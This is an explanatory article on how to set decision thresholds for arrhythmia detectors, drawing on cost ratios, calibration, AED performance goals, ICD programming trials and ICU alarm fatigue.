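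Smits does not reject the index altogether. In screening for a rare disease, a flag may lead only to a doctor's appointment, so it could be reasonable to treat a miss as much worse than a false alarm. But a researcher who counts one miss as equal to 49 false alarms should have chosen that number deliberately.

If a model is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, the threshold that maximises Youden's index equals the prevalence. Rousson and Zumbrunn illustrate this with a model that predicted death from coronary heart disease over 30 years. Of 4,658 people, 30% died of the disease, and the threshold that maximised the index was 0.306. For anyone who would choose treatment only at a much higher risk, or already at a much lower one, using this cut-off was worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

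Mishra and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.5, which implies that a missed case of AF is as harmful as a false alarm. Maximising accuracy implies the same. Maximising Youden's index on their Brazilian ECGs, where the prevalence of AF was 2%, would have implied that a missed case is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The ovarian tumour model shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The table applies the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report to 1,000 patients, of whom 410 have cancer. The last column shows how many more patients would die or become severely ill than with perfect classification, based on the paper's estimates of harm.

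| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Misses | False alarms | Extra patients severely harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from the harms) | 16 | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 2.2 | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 41% (prevalence) | 1.4 | 70 | 71 | 59 |
| 50% (default) | 1 | 98 | 59 | 82 |

The 6% threshold produces the most errors but the least harm. The 31% threshold produces the fewest errors, but with perfectly calibrated predictions the fewest errors would occur at 50%. The figures imply that about six in ten patients with a predicted risk between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the model underestimated risk in that range.

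### A worked example with AF

In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) applies the rule to AF detection from PPG, estimating both harms in US dollars. A false alarm costs $690.15, which covers a two-week patch monitor ($614) and a physician's visit ($76.15). A miss costs the patient's yearly risk of stroke multiplied by $44,929, the cost of treating a stroke. The three stroke risks below correspond to scores of 2, 3 and 4 on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a scale doctors use to estimate stroke risk in people with AF.

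| Yearly stroke risk | Cost of a miss | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 1.6 | 0.381 |
| 3.7% | $1,662 | 2.4 | 0.293 |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 3.6 | 0.218 |

The higher the patient's stroke risk, the weaker the evidence of AF that justifies a flag.

Bench tested these thresholds with a neural network on 15,377 PPG windows of 25 seconds each, from 24 people. At the default threshold of 0.5, the network missed 3,464 of the 5,797 windows with AF (38% of all windows) and wrongly flagged 409 of the other 9,580. At a stroke risk of 5.5%, these errors cost an average of $575 per window. Flagging every window would have cost $430, so at that stroke risk, using the default threshold was worse than sending everyone for a patch test without a detector.

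The main experiment was about which windows to discard, on the assumption that a watch can repeat a doubtful reading at almost no cost. The usual rule discards the windows whose scores are closest to 0.5. Bench compared it with a cost-aware rule, which discards the windows where acting on the detector's answer has the highest expected cost, and which also uses the thresholds in the table above. For each rule, Bench calculated the average cost of the windows kept while varying the share kept from 10% to 100%, then summarised the results as an area under the curve. The test was repeated with random noise added to the signals. This table shows the change in cost from using the cost-aware rule:

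| Yearly stroke risk | Clean signal | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −3.5% | −0.1% | +0.5% | 0.0% |
| 3.7% | −8.1% | −3.3% | −3.8% | −0.2% |
| 5.5% | −13.2% | −10.9% | −12.9% | −0.5% |

The cost-aware rule saved most when the two errors differed most in cost. On clean signals, more than half of the saving came from its lower threshold rather than its choice of windows to discard. When both rules used a threshold of 0.5, the savings on clean signals fell to 1.5%, 3.0% and 5.5%.

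Moderate noise raised false alarms at the 0.5 threshold from 409 to 3,746. Under heavy noise, the network flagged 93% of all windows, and no way of sorting them helped much. Bench calculated confidence intervals by resampling windows, not people. With only 24 people, those intervals understate how much the results might change with a different group.

### Weak points in the example

Bench calls the cost model a toy, and four of its simplifications affect the thresholds.

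In the model, a correct flag costs nothing. But a flagged person with AF needs the same patch test and physician's visit as a flagged person without it. Counting this $690 cost for correct flags reduces the net cost of a miss and raises the three thresholds from 0.381, 0.293 and 0.218 to 0.614, 0.415 and 0.279.

Bench also lists the costs that follow a confirmed diagnosis: a year of anticoagulants to prevent clots ($2,212), a follow-up visit ($76) and treatment for the bleeding these drugs sometimes cause ($1,138 on average). With these included, a correct flag costs $4,116, more than a miss at any of the three stroke risks, so a detector that never flagged anyone would cost the least.

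That absurd result arises because the $44,929 covers only the treatment of a stroke, not death, disability or the patient's own view of either. If avoiding a stroke were worth $500,000, an invented figure, and anticoagulants prevented every stroke, the threshold with the full $4,116 counted would be 7.6% at a stroke risk of 2.5% and 2.9% at a stroke risk of 5.5%. Flagging would never be worthwhile if avoiding a stroke were worth less than about $165,000 at the lower risk or $75,000 at the higher. The threshold depends far more on the value placed on avoiding a stroke than on the price of a patch test.

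Health economists usually combine length and quality of life in one measure, the quality-adjusted life-year. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' values matter more. They also point out that combining health and money requires deciding how much society is willing to pay for health.

Another problem is that the model counts a full year's stroke risk for every missed window. At a stroke risk of 2.5%, this puts the cost of the 3,464 missed windows at $3.9 million, whereas a year's expected stroke costs for all 24 people would be at most about $27,000. A watch that misses AF in one window may detect it in the next, so a single missed window does much less harm than a missed diagnosis. Later windows do not undo a false alarm in the same way, because a single alarm may be enough to send a person for a patch test. Both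 points favour a higher threshold for each window than for a whole period of monitoring. Consistent with this, Evans and colleagues found in their study of Medtronic alerts that ignoring episodes shorter than 15 minutes removed most false alerts and seldom delayed a diagnosis. Bench acknowledges the problem, but its recordings were too short to model repeated measurement.

Finally, the rule assumes that a miss does equal harm whatever the probability of AF. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the classic case, in which the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, from cases where they are not, and AF may well be one of these. Long episodes are easier to detect than short ones and probably carry a higher risk of stroke, so misses at low scores may be less harmful on average than misses at high scores. If so, a single cost ratio would set the threshold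 too low.

The derivation still holds, because the formula includes the harm of a correct flag, and harm can be measured in any unit as long as it is the same for both errors. But the example shows that the threshold is only as accurate as the four harm estimates used to calculate it.

### When scores are not accurate probabilities

The simple rule fails if AF is not present in 20% of the cases that score 20%. This mismatch is common in neural networks, partly because developers often train them on data with an artificially high share of disease.

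*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a network for detecting weakly pumping hearts. In 4,092 patients from outside the training data, the network's average predicted probability was 28.4%, but only 8.72% had the condition. It overestimated the odds by a nearly uniform factor of about 7.5, so a raw score of 20% meant a true risk of about 3%. A doctor who judged a miss four times as harmful as a false alarm would flag every patient with a risk above 20%. Applied to the network's raw scores, that threshold would be right only if a miss were about 30 times as harmful.

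The developers then fitted a simple correction, called Platt scaling, on separate patients. It lowered the average prediction to 8.6% but left the area under the ROC curve at 0.878. With the threshold converted to the new scale, the network flagged the same patients as before, with a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%. Poor calibration therefore need not make a detector worse at separating patients, but it makes the threshold misleading. The threshold of 0.45 on the raw scores seems to correspond to treating a missed case as about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, but on the corrected scale the ratio is about 9.

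Few studies check calibration. Only 3 of the 20 studies in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death*, a 2026 review, reported it. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, another 2026 review, found no formal assessment of it in any study. For AF, *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* reports that only a minority of studies gave calibration statistics. One network in that review substantially overestimated the risk of new AF in a low-risk group, and a simple adjustment to the group's baseline rate largely corrected the error.

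Calibration is hard to measure when the disease is rare. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, agree that developers should report it whenever doctors use a network's output as a risk estimate and not just as a yes or no. But their screening study had only 32 cases (0.054% of the people tested), which they considered too few for a useful estimate of calibration.

Flores and colleagues show that a detector with one fixed threshold does not need accurate probabilities everywhere, as long as the true risk is above the threshold probability in the patients it flags and below it in the rest. A calibrated model can still be useless, for example if it gives every patient the average risk. If the scores are not calibrated, a device maker can measure sensitivity and specificity at many thresholds and choose the best operating point by the slope rule. This requires a good estimate of prevalence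 in the people who will use the device, and the maker has to repeat the choice if the prevalence changes.

### Thresholds chosen without stated costs

The usual objection to this approach is that nobody can put harms as different as a stroke, a bleed, a week of worry and a $614 patch test on one numerical scale. Nixon and colleagues think this is the main reason doctors have not adopted the rule, since it requires four costs before it gives an answer.

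A threshold implies a cost ratio even when nobody states one. Smits observes that any cut-off is the best one for some ratio. The exception is a point in a dent of the ROC curve, which is not best for any ratio. For a calibrated threshold, the ratio is *r* = (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold. The model for children's ECGs reached 95% sensitivity only at a threshold of 0.022. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that choice would mean that missing an abnormal ECG was 44 times as harmful as a false alarm. A paediatric cardiologist could judge whether that is sensible without having estimated any costs.

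Nixon and colleagues use the formula this way at the bedside. A patient with a 20% probability of disease needs treatment only if failing to treat is at least four times as harmful as treating unnecessarily. The doctor and patient can compare one kind of harm at a time, such as illness and then money, and weigh the kinds against each other only if they lead to different decisions.

Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of false positives one would accept to find one true case, and setting a reasonable lower and upper limit on that number. A cardiologist whose limits are 5 and 50 false alarms per case of AF needs a threshold between 2% and 17%. The detector's performance across that range then shows whether the remaining disagreement matters. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had little effect on the performance of the network that Mishra and colleagues tested, although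 for calibrated scores it would mean accepting at most 0.4 false positives per true case instead of 2.3. Disagreement between those two ratios would therefore make little difference for that network.

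## What balance suits a device that gives an electric shock?

A defibrillator can treat the rhythm it detects within seconds, before any doctor has seen the ECG. A rescuer attaches an automated external defibrillator (AED) to someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the ECG and advises whether to shock. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin with a wire in the heart and checks every beat for years. With either device, a miss can leave a lethal rhythm untreated, and a false alarm can cause an unnecessary shock. But rescuers attach an AED mostly to people without a pulse, while most people with an ICD are going about their day, so the two devices need different balances of sensitivity and specificity.

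### The goals for AEDs

The American Heart Association published performance goals for AEDs in 1997. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, list them with the smallest acceptable number of test recordings:

| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Minimum recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF (waves above 0.2 millivolts) | Shock | Sensitivity above 90% | 200 |
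| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Sensitivity above 75% | 50 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Specificity above 99% | 100 |
| Asystole | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 100 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 30 |

The performance goals for AEDs allow a device to miss almost one case of coarse VF in ten, even though VF kills within minutes, but to advise a shock for fewer than one normal rhythm in a hundred. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* explains that the goals are based on the risk and benefit of shocking each rhythm. A shock can disrupt a normal heartbeat, and *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* puts specificity first because a wrong shock could cause a cardiac arrest.

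A miss delays the shock but does not rule it out, because the AED analyses the rhythm again about two minutes later. Asystole and most other non-shockable rhythms in a collapsed person already leave the patient without a pulse, so a wrong shock has less circulation to disrupt, which fits their looser specificity goal of 95%. The sensitivity goal for rapid ventricular tachycardia is probably lower because it resembles fast rhythms from the atria and because some patients with it still have a pulse.

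The goals are still in use. The American Heart Association left them unchanged when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, and the international defibrillator standard, IEC 60601-2-4, adopted them. In 2026, both Lim and colleagues and *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* tested against them.

Most shocks from an AED that only just met the goals would still be correct, because rescuers use AEDs where shockable rhythms are common. In one hospital study, 23% of adults with an apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. HMP Global Learning Network calculates that, at that rate, a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 96.4%, meaning that 96.4% of the shocks it advised would be correct. At 95% specificity, the figure would be 84%.

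*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) examined 3,448 rhythms that AEDs had analysed during cardiac arrests outside hospital between 1995 and 1997. Sensitivity was 81.0% and specificity 99.9%, with 130 missed shocks and two inappropriate ones. Operators caused 70 of the missed shocks and the devices caused 55; reviewers could not classify the other five. The figures imply about 684 shockable rhythms, so device errors led to missed shocks in about 8% of them, which is just within the goal for VF.

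Sometimes the threshold is a voltage. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose atria were fibrillating while his ventricles beat only occasionally. When the ventricular beats paused, the AED mistook the small atrial waves for VF and gave a shock. This device's amplitude threshold was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other AEDs. A low threshold helps to catch VF with small waves, but the American Heart Association's scheme classes a rhythm below 0.1 millivolts as asystole.

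### The cost of waiting and the cost of pausing

*Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Ruiz de Gauna, Irusta and colleagues, 2014) reports that when someone collapses with VF in front of a witness, the chance of survival falls by 10 to 12% for every minute without a shock. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with rescue breaths, slows the fall to 3 or 4% a minute. A miss that delays a shock by two minutes therefore lowers the chance of survival by roughly 6 to 8% with CPR and 20 to 24% without it.

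A conventional AED also tells the rescuer to stop compressions while it analyses the rhythm, because compressions distort the ECG. Ruiz de Gauna and colleagues report that this took between 5.2 and 28.4 seconds in commercial AEDs. They cite a multicentre study in which survival to hospital discharge was 18% lower for every extra five seconds of pause before a shock. This is an association, and crews who paused for longer may have differed in other ways, but blood does stop flowing when compressions stop.

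Reading the ECG during compressions would avoid the pause, but compressions distort the recording. At 100 to 120 a minute, they produce electrical waves at about 2 cycles per second, with weaker waves at multiples of that rate. These overlap with human VF, which is strongest at 3 to 5 cycles per second, so a filter that removes the compression waves also removes part of the VF. The distortion can look like a regular heartbeat and hide VF, or look chaotic and mimic it. Ordinary AED algorithms tested on recordings made during compressions had a sensitivity of 58.4% and a specificity of 90.8% in one study, and 81.5% and 67.2% in another. By 2014, purpose-built methods usually had a sensitivity above 90%, but their specificity rarely exceeded 85%.

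Even a short pause in chest compressions makes rhythm detection much more accurate. In *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a neural network analysed ten-second stretches of ECG. With compressions throughout, its sensitivity for VF was 91.4% and its specificity for asystole was 88.5%. With two to three seconds free of compressions, these rose to 96.2% and 97.5%. The pause gave the network better information, which moved the whole ROC curve, whereas changing the threshold could not have raised both figures at once.

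### Checking twice

Some AEDs now combine the two approaches by analysing the rhythm during compressions and pausing only to confirm a suspected VF. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, studied one such device, made by Schiller, in a secondary analysis of the DEFI 2022 trial. The Paris Fire Brigade used it on 285 patients whose first analysis had led to a shock recommendation. Three emergency physicians read the recordings to establish the true rhythm, and the final analysis covered 3,144 decisions.

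VF often returns after a successful shock, and 82% of these recurrences happen within the first minute. A conventional AED does not check the rhythm again until two minutes have passed. After one minute of CPR, the Schiller device analyses 16 seconds of ECG while compressions continue. If it detects a shockable rhythm, it prompts the rescuer to stop, analyses five seconds of clean ECG, and then either advises a shock or prompts the rescuer to resume. If it detects no shockable rhythm during compressions, CPR continues and the device repeats the check until the usual pause at two minutes.

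| True rhythm | Check during compressions | Check in the pause | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VF (sensitivity) | 92.9% (380 of 409) | 98.4% (374 of 380) | 91.4% (374 of 409) |
| Other organised rhythms (specificity) | 95.2% (885 of 930) | 93.3% (42 of 45) | 99.7% (927 of 930) |
| Asystole (specificity) | 86.5% (463 of 535) | 100% (72 of 72) | 100% (535 of 535) |

A patient with VF gets an early shock only if both checks detect the VF, so the combined sensitivity is 0.929 × 0.984 = 0.914. A patient with an organised rhythm gets a wrong shock only if both checks are wrong, so the combined false-alarm rate is 0.048 × 0.067 = 0.003, and the specificity is 99.7%. The confirmation lowered sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points and removed 42 of the 45 false alarms.

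The multiplication works because the pause check's figures come only from patients whom the compression check had flagged. Multiplying the figures of two detectors tested separately would be valid only if their errors were unrelated. If the same unusual ECGs cause false alarms in both, the true combined specificity is lower than the calculated figure.

Confirmation can remove flags but not add them, so the two steps combined cannot be more sensitive than the compression check alone. That check should therefore have a lower threshold than a detector that triggers shocks by itself. Its false alarms cause a pause with a median length of ten seconds, and under the rule that the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm, less harmful false alarms call for a lower threshold.

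The compression check still wrongly interrupted CPR 117 times for asystole or another organised rhythm. Of the patients checked, 28% had at least one needless interruption, and one patient in asystole had six. But the median time from the return of VF to the next shock was 53 seconds, down from 117 seconds among patients the same service treated in 2017. Each extra minute of VF lowers survival by 3 to 4%, about as much as the rule of thumb predicts for any other minute of delay. The compression check missed 29 cases of VF, which had to wait for a later analysis, but the standard analysis detected all 283 of its VF recordings.

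These results cover a narrow group of patients, all of whom had started with a shockable rhythm. Only three cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia occurred. Nobody had a normal rhythm during compressions, so the strictest of the 1997 goals, the one for normal rhythm, went untested in the setting the algorithm was built for. Two of the eight authors work for Schiller, and one of them holds the patents.

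### Leaving some analyses undecided

A rival algorithm, cprINSIGHT, can return "shock", "no shock" or "pause needed". When Didon and colleagues recalculated its results from a 2021 study of 365 patients, they found that it left 215 of 726 analyses (about 30%) undecided.

Undecided analyses affect how cprINSIGHT's figures should be read, as inconclusive recordings do for watches. Of 110 analyses with VF, cprINSIGHT correctly advised a shock during compressions in 90, a sensitivity of 81.8%. Excluding the 15 undecided analyses raises the sensitivity to 94.7%. Lim and colleagues point out that cprINSIGHT's published performance covers only the decided analyses.

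After a pause and a second analysis of the undecided cases, the two algorithms look more alike:

| | Schiller | cprINSIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for VF | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Specificity, other organised rhythms | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Specificity, asystole | 100% | 97.5% |
| Share of analyses leading to a second analysis | 27.7% | 29.6% |

The Schiller algorithm missed 35 of 409 cases of VF and cprINSIGHT missed 5 of 110, a difference that could be due to chance. The devices have similar figures in the bottom row, but they differ most in which patients they paused for. Most of the Schiller device's pauses were for patients who had VF, whereas 199 of cprINSIGHT's were for patients with asystole or another non-shockable rhythm. cprINSIGHT paused in about a third of all analyses of non-shockable rhythms, compared with 8% for Schiller.

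That does not make cprINSIGHT worse. It is meant to let CPR continue through the two-minute mark, when a conventional AED would have stopped it for everyone, so any pause it prompts would have happened anyway. The Schiller device checks earlier, so its needless pauses are extra. A false alarm from the Schiller device can therefore do a little harm, while the same false alarm from cprINSIGHT only misses a chance to avoid a routine pause.

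### Three networks and a sensitivity floor

Lim and colleagues, at the University of Connecticut and the AED maker Defibtech, tried to avoid the pause almost entirely. They trained three identical neural networks on ECGs with compression artefact. Shockable rhythms made up 50% of the training examples for one network, 80% for another and 20% for the third. The balanced network classifies each ECG first. If its output is "shock", the network trained mostly on shockable rhythms classifies the ECG again, and if its output is "no shock", the network trained mostly on non-shockable rhythms does. If the second network disagrees, despite its bias towards the first network's answer, the cascade returns "undecided".

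All three networks use the same threshold, 0.70. Lim and colleagues chose it on validation recordings, before looking at the test results. They tried a series of thresholds, kept those at which sensitivity still met the American Heart Association's goals under strong compression artefact, and took the one with the highest specificity. They first averaged the scores within each recording so that long recordings would not dominate, which moved the choice from 0.62 to 0.70. They chose a threshold for each rival network in the same way, so the comparison did not depend on a single threshold that happened to suit the cascade.

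This procedure sets a minimum sensitivity without specifying how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. The balanced network was trained on equal shares of shockable and non-shockable rhythms. If its scores were accurate for that mix, a score of 0.70 would mean about a 41% probability of a shockable rhythm among adults, where the prevalence is 23%. A threshold of 0.70 would then imply that a miss is about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. Without the adjustment for prevalence, the same threshold would imply that a false alarm is 2.3 times as harmful as a miss.

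The test mixed clean ECGs from 464 people, 72 of whom had shockable rhythms, with compression artefact recorded from other patients. Lim and colleagues repeated it with six combinations of added noise and at two levels of artefact. The artefact was as powerful as the ECG at one level (0 decibels) and twice as powerful at the other (−3 decibels).

| | Goal | Artefact equal to ECG | Artefact twice as powerful |
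|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, normal rhythm | above 99% | 99.20–99.43% | 98.43–98.67% |
| Specificity, other non-shockable rhythms | above 95% | 95.48–96.20% | 93.89–94.54% |
| Sensitivity, coarse VF | above 90% | 95.77–98.29% | at least 92.07% |
| Specificity, asystole | above 95% | 86.67–91.48% | 85.00–90.00% |

Only the first two rows include enough people to judge against the goals. The cascade met both goals at the weaker level under all six noise conditions, but met neither at the stronger level under any of them. Only nine people had asystole, so the low figures for it are uncertain, but the Schiller algorithm had the same weakness during compressions.

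At the stronger artefact level, sensitivity was above its goal but specificity fell short, so a somewhat higher threshold might have met both goals. However, choosing that threshold after seeing these results would have turned the test set into a second validation set. Ruiz de Gauna and colleagues also note that the strength of the artefact relative to the ECG is unknown in real cardiac arrests, so nobody knows which level is closer to practice.

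Lim and colleagues left between 1.07% and 1.48% of recordings undecided and counted these as "no shock". An undecided VF therefore counted as a miss and an undecided normal rhythm as a correct result, whereas a stricter rule counts every inconclusive result as an error. Their rule is reasonable for judging wrong shocks, because an undecided device would not give one. But if just 0.5% of the normal rhythms were undecided, counting them as false alarms would put specificity below 99%.

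The cascade's advantage over simpler designs is modest. A single network with about as many parameters matched its sensitivity for VF but missed the goal for normal rhythm in all six conditions. Another network with a different architecture passed in five of the six and did not differ significantly from the cascade on any measure, although it took six times as long to produce a result. The test covered only the classifier, so it cannot show how much less often rescuers would stop compressions.

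### Heart rate and time as an ICD's threshold

An ICD gets a clean signal from inside the heart, but its patients' rhythms are harder to classify because exercise or an attack of AF can produce a ventricular rate as fast as a dangerous tachycardia. The device can respond with antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small pulses that often ends ventricular tachycardia painlessly, or with a shock, which is very unpleasant for a conscious person. Doctors call either therapy inappropriate if the rhythm was not ventricular tachycardia or VF.

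Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, explain that detection starts with a heart rate that the rhythm must exceed and a length of time for which it must do so. Raising either one works like raising a threshold. Further tests, called discriminators, then try to separate ventricular rhythms from the rest by checking whether the rate jumped suddenly, whether the beats are regular, and whether each beat's waveform resembles the patient's normal one. Medtronic's waveform test, for example, counts a beat as normal if it matches the stored normal beat by at least 70%. Lowering that figure prevents more inappropriate therapy but makes the device more likely to withhold treatment for a real ventricular tachycardia.

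For years doctors programmed ICDs for early detection, on the reasoning that a lethal rhythm should get treatment as fast as possible. The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss presented in 2012, tested that reasoning. It randomised 1,500 patients who had an ICD as a precaution, because their hearts put them at risk, to one of three settings:

- Conventional: treatment from 170 beats a minute.
- High-rate: treatment only from 200 beats a minute.
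- Delayed: a wait of 60 seconds before treating rhythms between 170 and 199 beats a minute.

With the high-rate setting, first inappropriate therapies occurred at about a fifth of the rate seen with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.21), and deaths at slightly under half the rate (hazard ratio 0.45). The delayed setting also reduced inappropriate therapy. The less sensitive high-rate setting did better on both unnecessary shocks and protection, although doctors had expected a trade-off between them.

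ADVANCE III tested the effect of duration alone, comparing ICDs that needed 18 of the last 24 beat intervals to be fast with ICDs that needed 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, an interval lasts 0.3 seconds, so the minimum wait rose from 5.4 to 9 seconds. Fleeman and Aleong report that the longer wait led to fewer inappropriate shocks and no more fainting, which an untreated fast rhythm can cause. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* pooled the studies of such settings and found 30% lower mortality, or 26% in the four randomised trials alone (95% interval 11% to 40%), with no significant difference in fainting.

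### Why fewer detections could save lives

Part of the explanation is that many correct detections did not help the patient. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) notes that the less aggressive settings also reduced appropriate therapy, without more adverse outcomes, which suggests that many slower ventricular tachycardias end by themselves. If an ICD treats one of these after a few seconds, the detection counts as a true positive, but the patient gains nothing. Sensitivity matters for rhythms that will not stop in time, and waiting is an easy way to identify them.

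That explains why waiting did little harm, but not why it would prevent deaths. The therapies themselves may damage the heart. Fleeman and Aleong cite a cohort in which one inappropriate shock was associated with 1.6 times the risk of death, and five with 3.7 times the risk. But sicker hearts also produce more fast rhythms and so receive more shocks. In another study, of 1,411 ICD patients, repeated inappropriate shocks due to AF were associated with higher mortality, while shocks due to a broken lead were not. If the current itself were raising mortality, the reason for the shock should matter less.

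*Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined the 71 deaths in the trial. Patients who had received an appropriate shock had 6.3 times the risk of death, and those who had received inappropriate therapy had 2.6 times the risk. Appropriate pacing alone carried no measurable extra risk (hazard ratio 1.02), but the interval of 0.36 to 2.88 is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

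These associations mix the effects of shocks with those of illness, but the comparison between the trial's arms avoids this problem because randomisation spread sicker and less sick patients evenly. Unless the difference in deaths arose by chance, the settings must have had some effect, through the therapies or through what followed them. In the analysis by Ruwald and colleagues, conventional programming still doubled the risk of death independently of the recorded therapies, close to the 2.2-fold risk implied by the trial's hazard ratio of 0.45. If avoided therapies explained the whole benefit, accounting for them should have reduced that risk much more.

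Chance may well explain part of the effect. There were 71 deaths across three groups in an average of 1.4 years, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably, and the confidence interval around the doubled risk runs from 1.06 to 3.71. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating. The pooled reduction of about a quarter in the randomised trials is a safer estimate than a halving.

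In an editorial on the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised physicians to prefer "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" (quoted in Stuart's news report, *AHA*). He accepted that this would systematically miss some important arrhythmias, but judged that patients would still live longer overall.

### Other patients and newer devices

How much a higher cut-off helps depends on how well the device already tells rhythms apart. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* (Kolb, Sturmer and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the OPTION trial, in which every patient had an ICD with wires in both an atrium and a ventricle. Half of the devices used both signals to identify the rhythm (dual-chamber settings), and the other half used simpler rules, as a device with one wire would (single-chamber settings). The paper counted the patients with shocks at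 rates of at least 170 beats a minute, then those with shocks at 200 and above. The patient numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

| Settings | Cut-off | Patients with an inappropriate shock | Patients with an appropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-chamber (223 patients) | 170 | 7.6% (17) | 15.2% (34) |
| Single-chamber | 200 | 4.5% (10) | 13.5% (30) |
| Dual-chamber (230 patients) | 170 | 3.9% (9) | 12.2% (28) |
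| Dual-chamber | 200 | 3.5% (8) | 10.4% (24) |

With single-chamber settings, the higher cut-off would have spared about seven patients an inappropriate shock and left about four without an appropriate one. That is worthwhile if losing an appropriate shock does less than 1.75 times as much net harm as receiving an inappropriate one. With dual-chamber settings, it would have spared one patient and left four untreated, so it would be worthwhile only if a lost shock did less than a quarter as much harm as an inappropriate one. These numbers are small, and because the devices waited only 12 beats in the range between the two cut-offs, some of the shocks counted as appropriate may have treated rhythms that were about to stop. Even so, the comparison shows that a good discriminator can remove most of the benefit of a higher cut-off.

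MADIT-RIT recorded no appropriate shocks between 170 and 200 beats a minute, but OPTION recorded some. Kolb and colleagues warn that a trial with less than three years of follow-up cannot rule out such events over the life of a device. MADIT-RIT also excluded patients with lasting AF, who are especially prone to inappropriate therapy, and had no single-chamber arm. Its patients had their ICDs as a precaution, so its results are weak evidence about people who have already survived a ventricular arrhythmia. A slow but dangerous tachycardia is a known possibility in these people, so a doctor has reason to set the cut-off below its rate.

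Changing the settings of older devices has had a smaller measured effect. Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, reprogrammed the devices of 193 patients with higher rate cut-offs and longer detection times and compared them with 254 earlier patients of the same clinic. None of the reprogrammed patients received inappropriate therapy or fainted, compared with 2.4% and 2.8% of the earlier patients. Mortality was 4.1% in the reprogrammed group and 3.5% in the earlier group, but with 17 deaths across both groups the study could not have detected a reduction of a quarter. Nearly all the patients were male veterans. Martini and colleagues also cite a national registry in which doctors reprogrammed 64% of older ICDs within 20 months of MADIT-RIT, but gave only 2% the high-rate or delayed settings that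 the trial supported.

Newer ICDs give fewer inappropriate shocks. Fleeman and Aleong report these shocks in 13 to 17% of patients in the early large trials, an average of 6.4% a year across 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, and 1.9% a year in a study of devices with newer detection algorithms. If a less sensitive setting prevented four-fifths of these shocks, it would spare about five patients in a hundred each year at the 6.4% rate, but only one or two at the 1.9% rate. The dangerous rhythms it might miss would be just as common as before, so the case for raising the rate cut-off further weakens as detection algorithms improve.

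## What balance suits a monitor whose alarms people must check?

Bedside monitors in intensive care units and recorders implanted under the skin detect arrhythmias but do not treat them. When either device flags an arrhythmia, a nurse, technician or doctor has to look at the recording and decide what to do. A false alarm harms the patient much less than an unnecessary shock, but it takes up staff time. It may also make staff slower to answer the next alarm, so the harm of one false alarm depends on how many others there are.

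### False alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for one month. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types and found that 88.8% were false.

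| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| VF | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (50 to 100 beats a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (50 beats a minute or fewer) | 1,260 | 97% |

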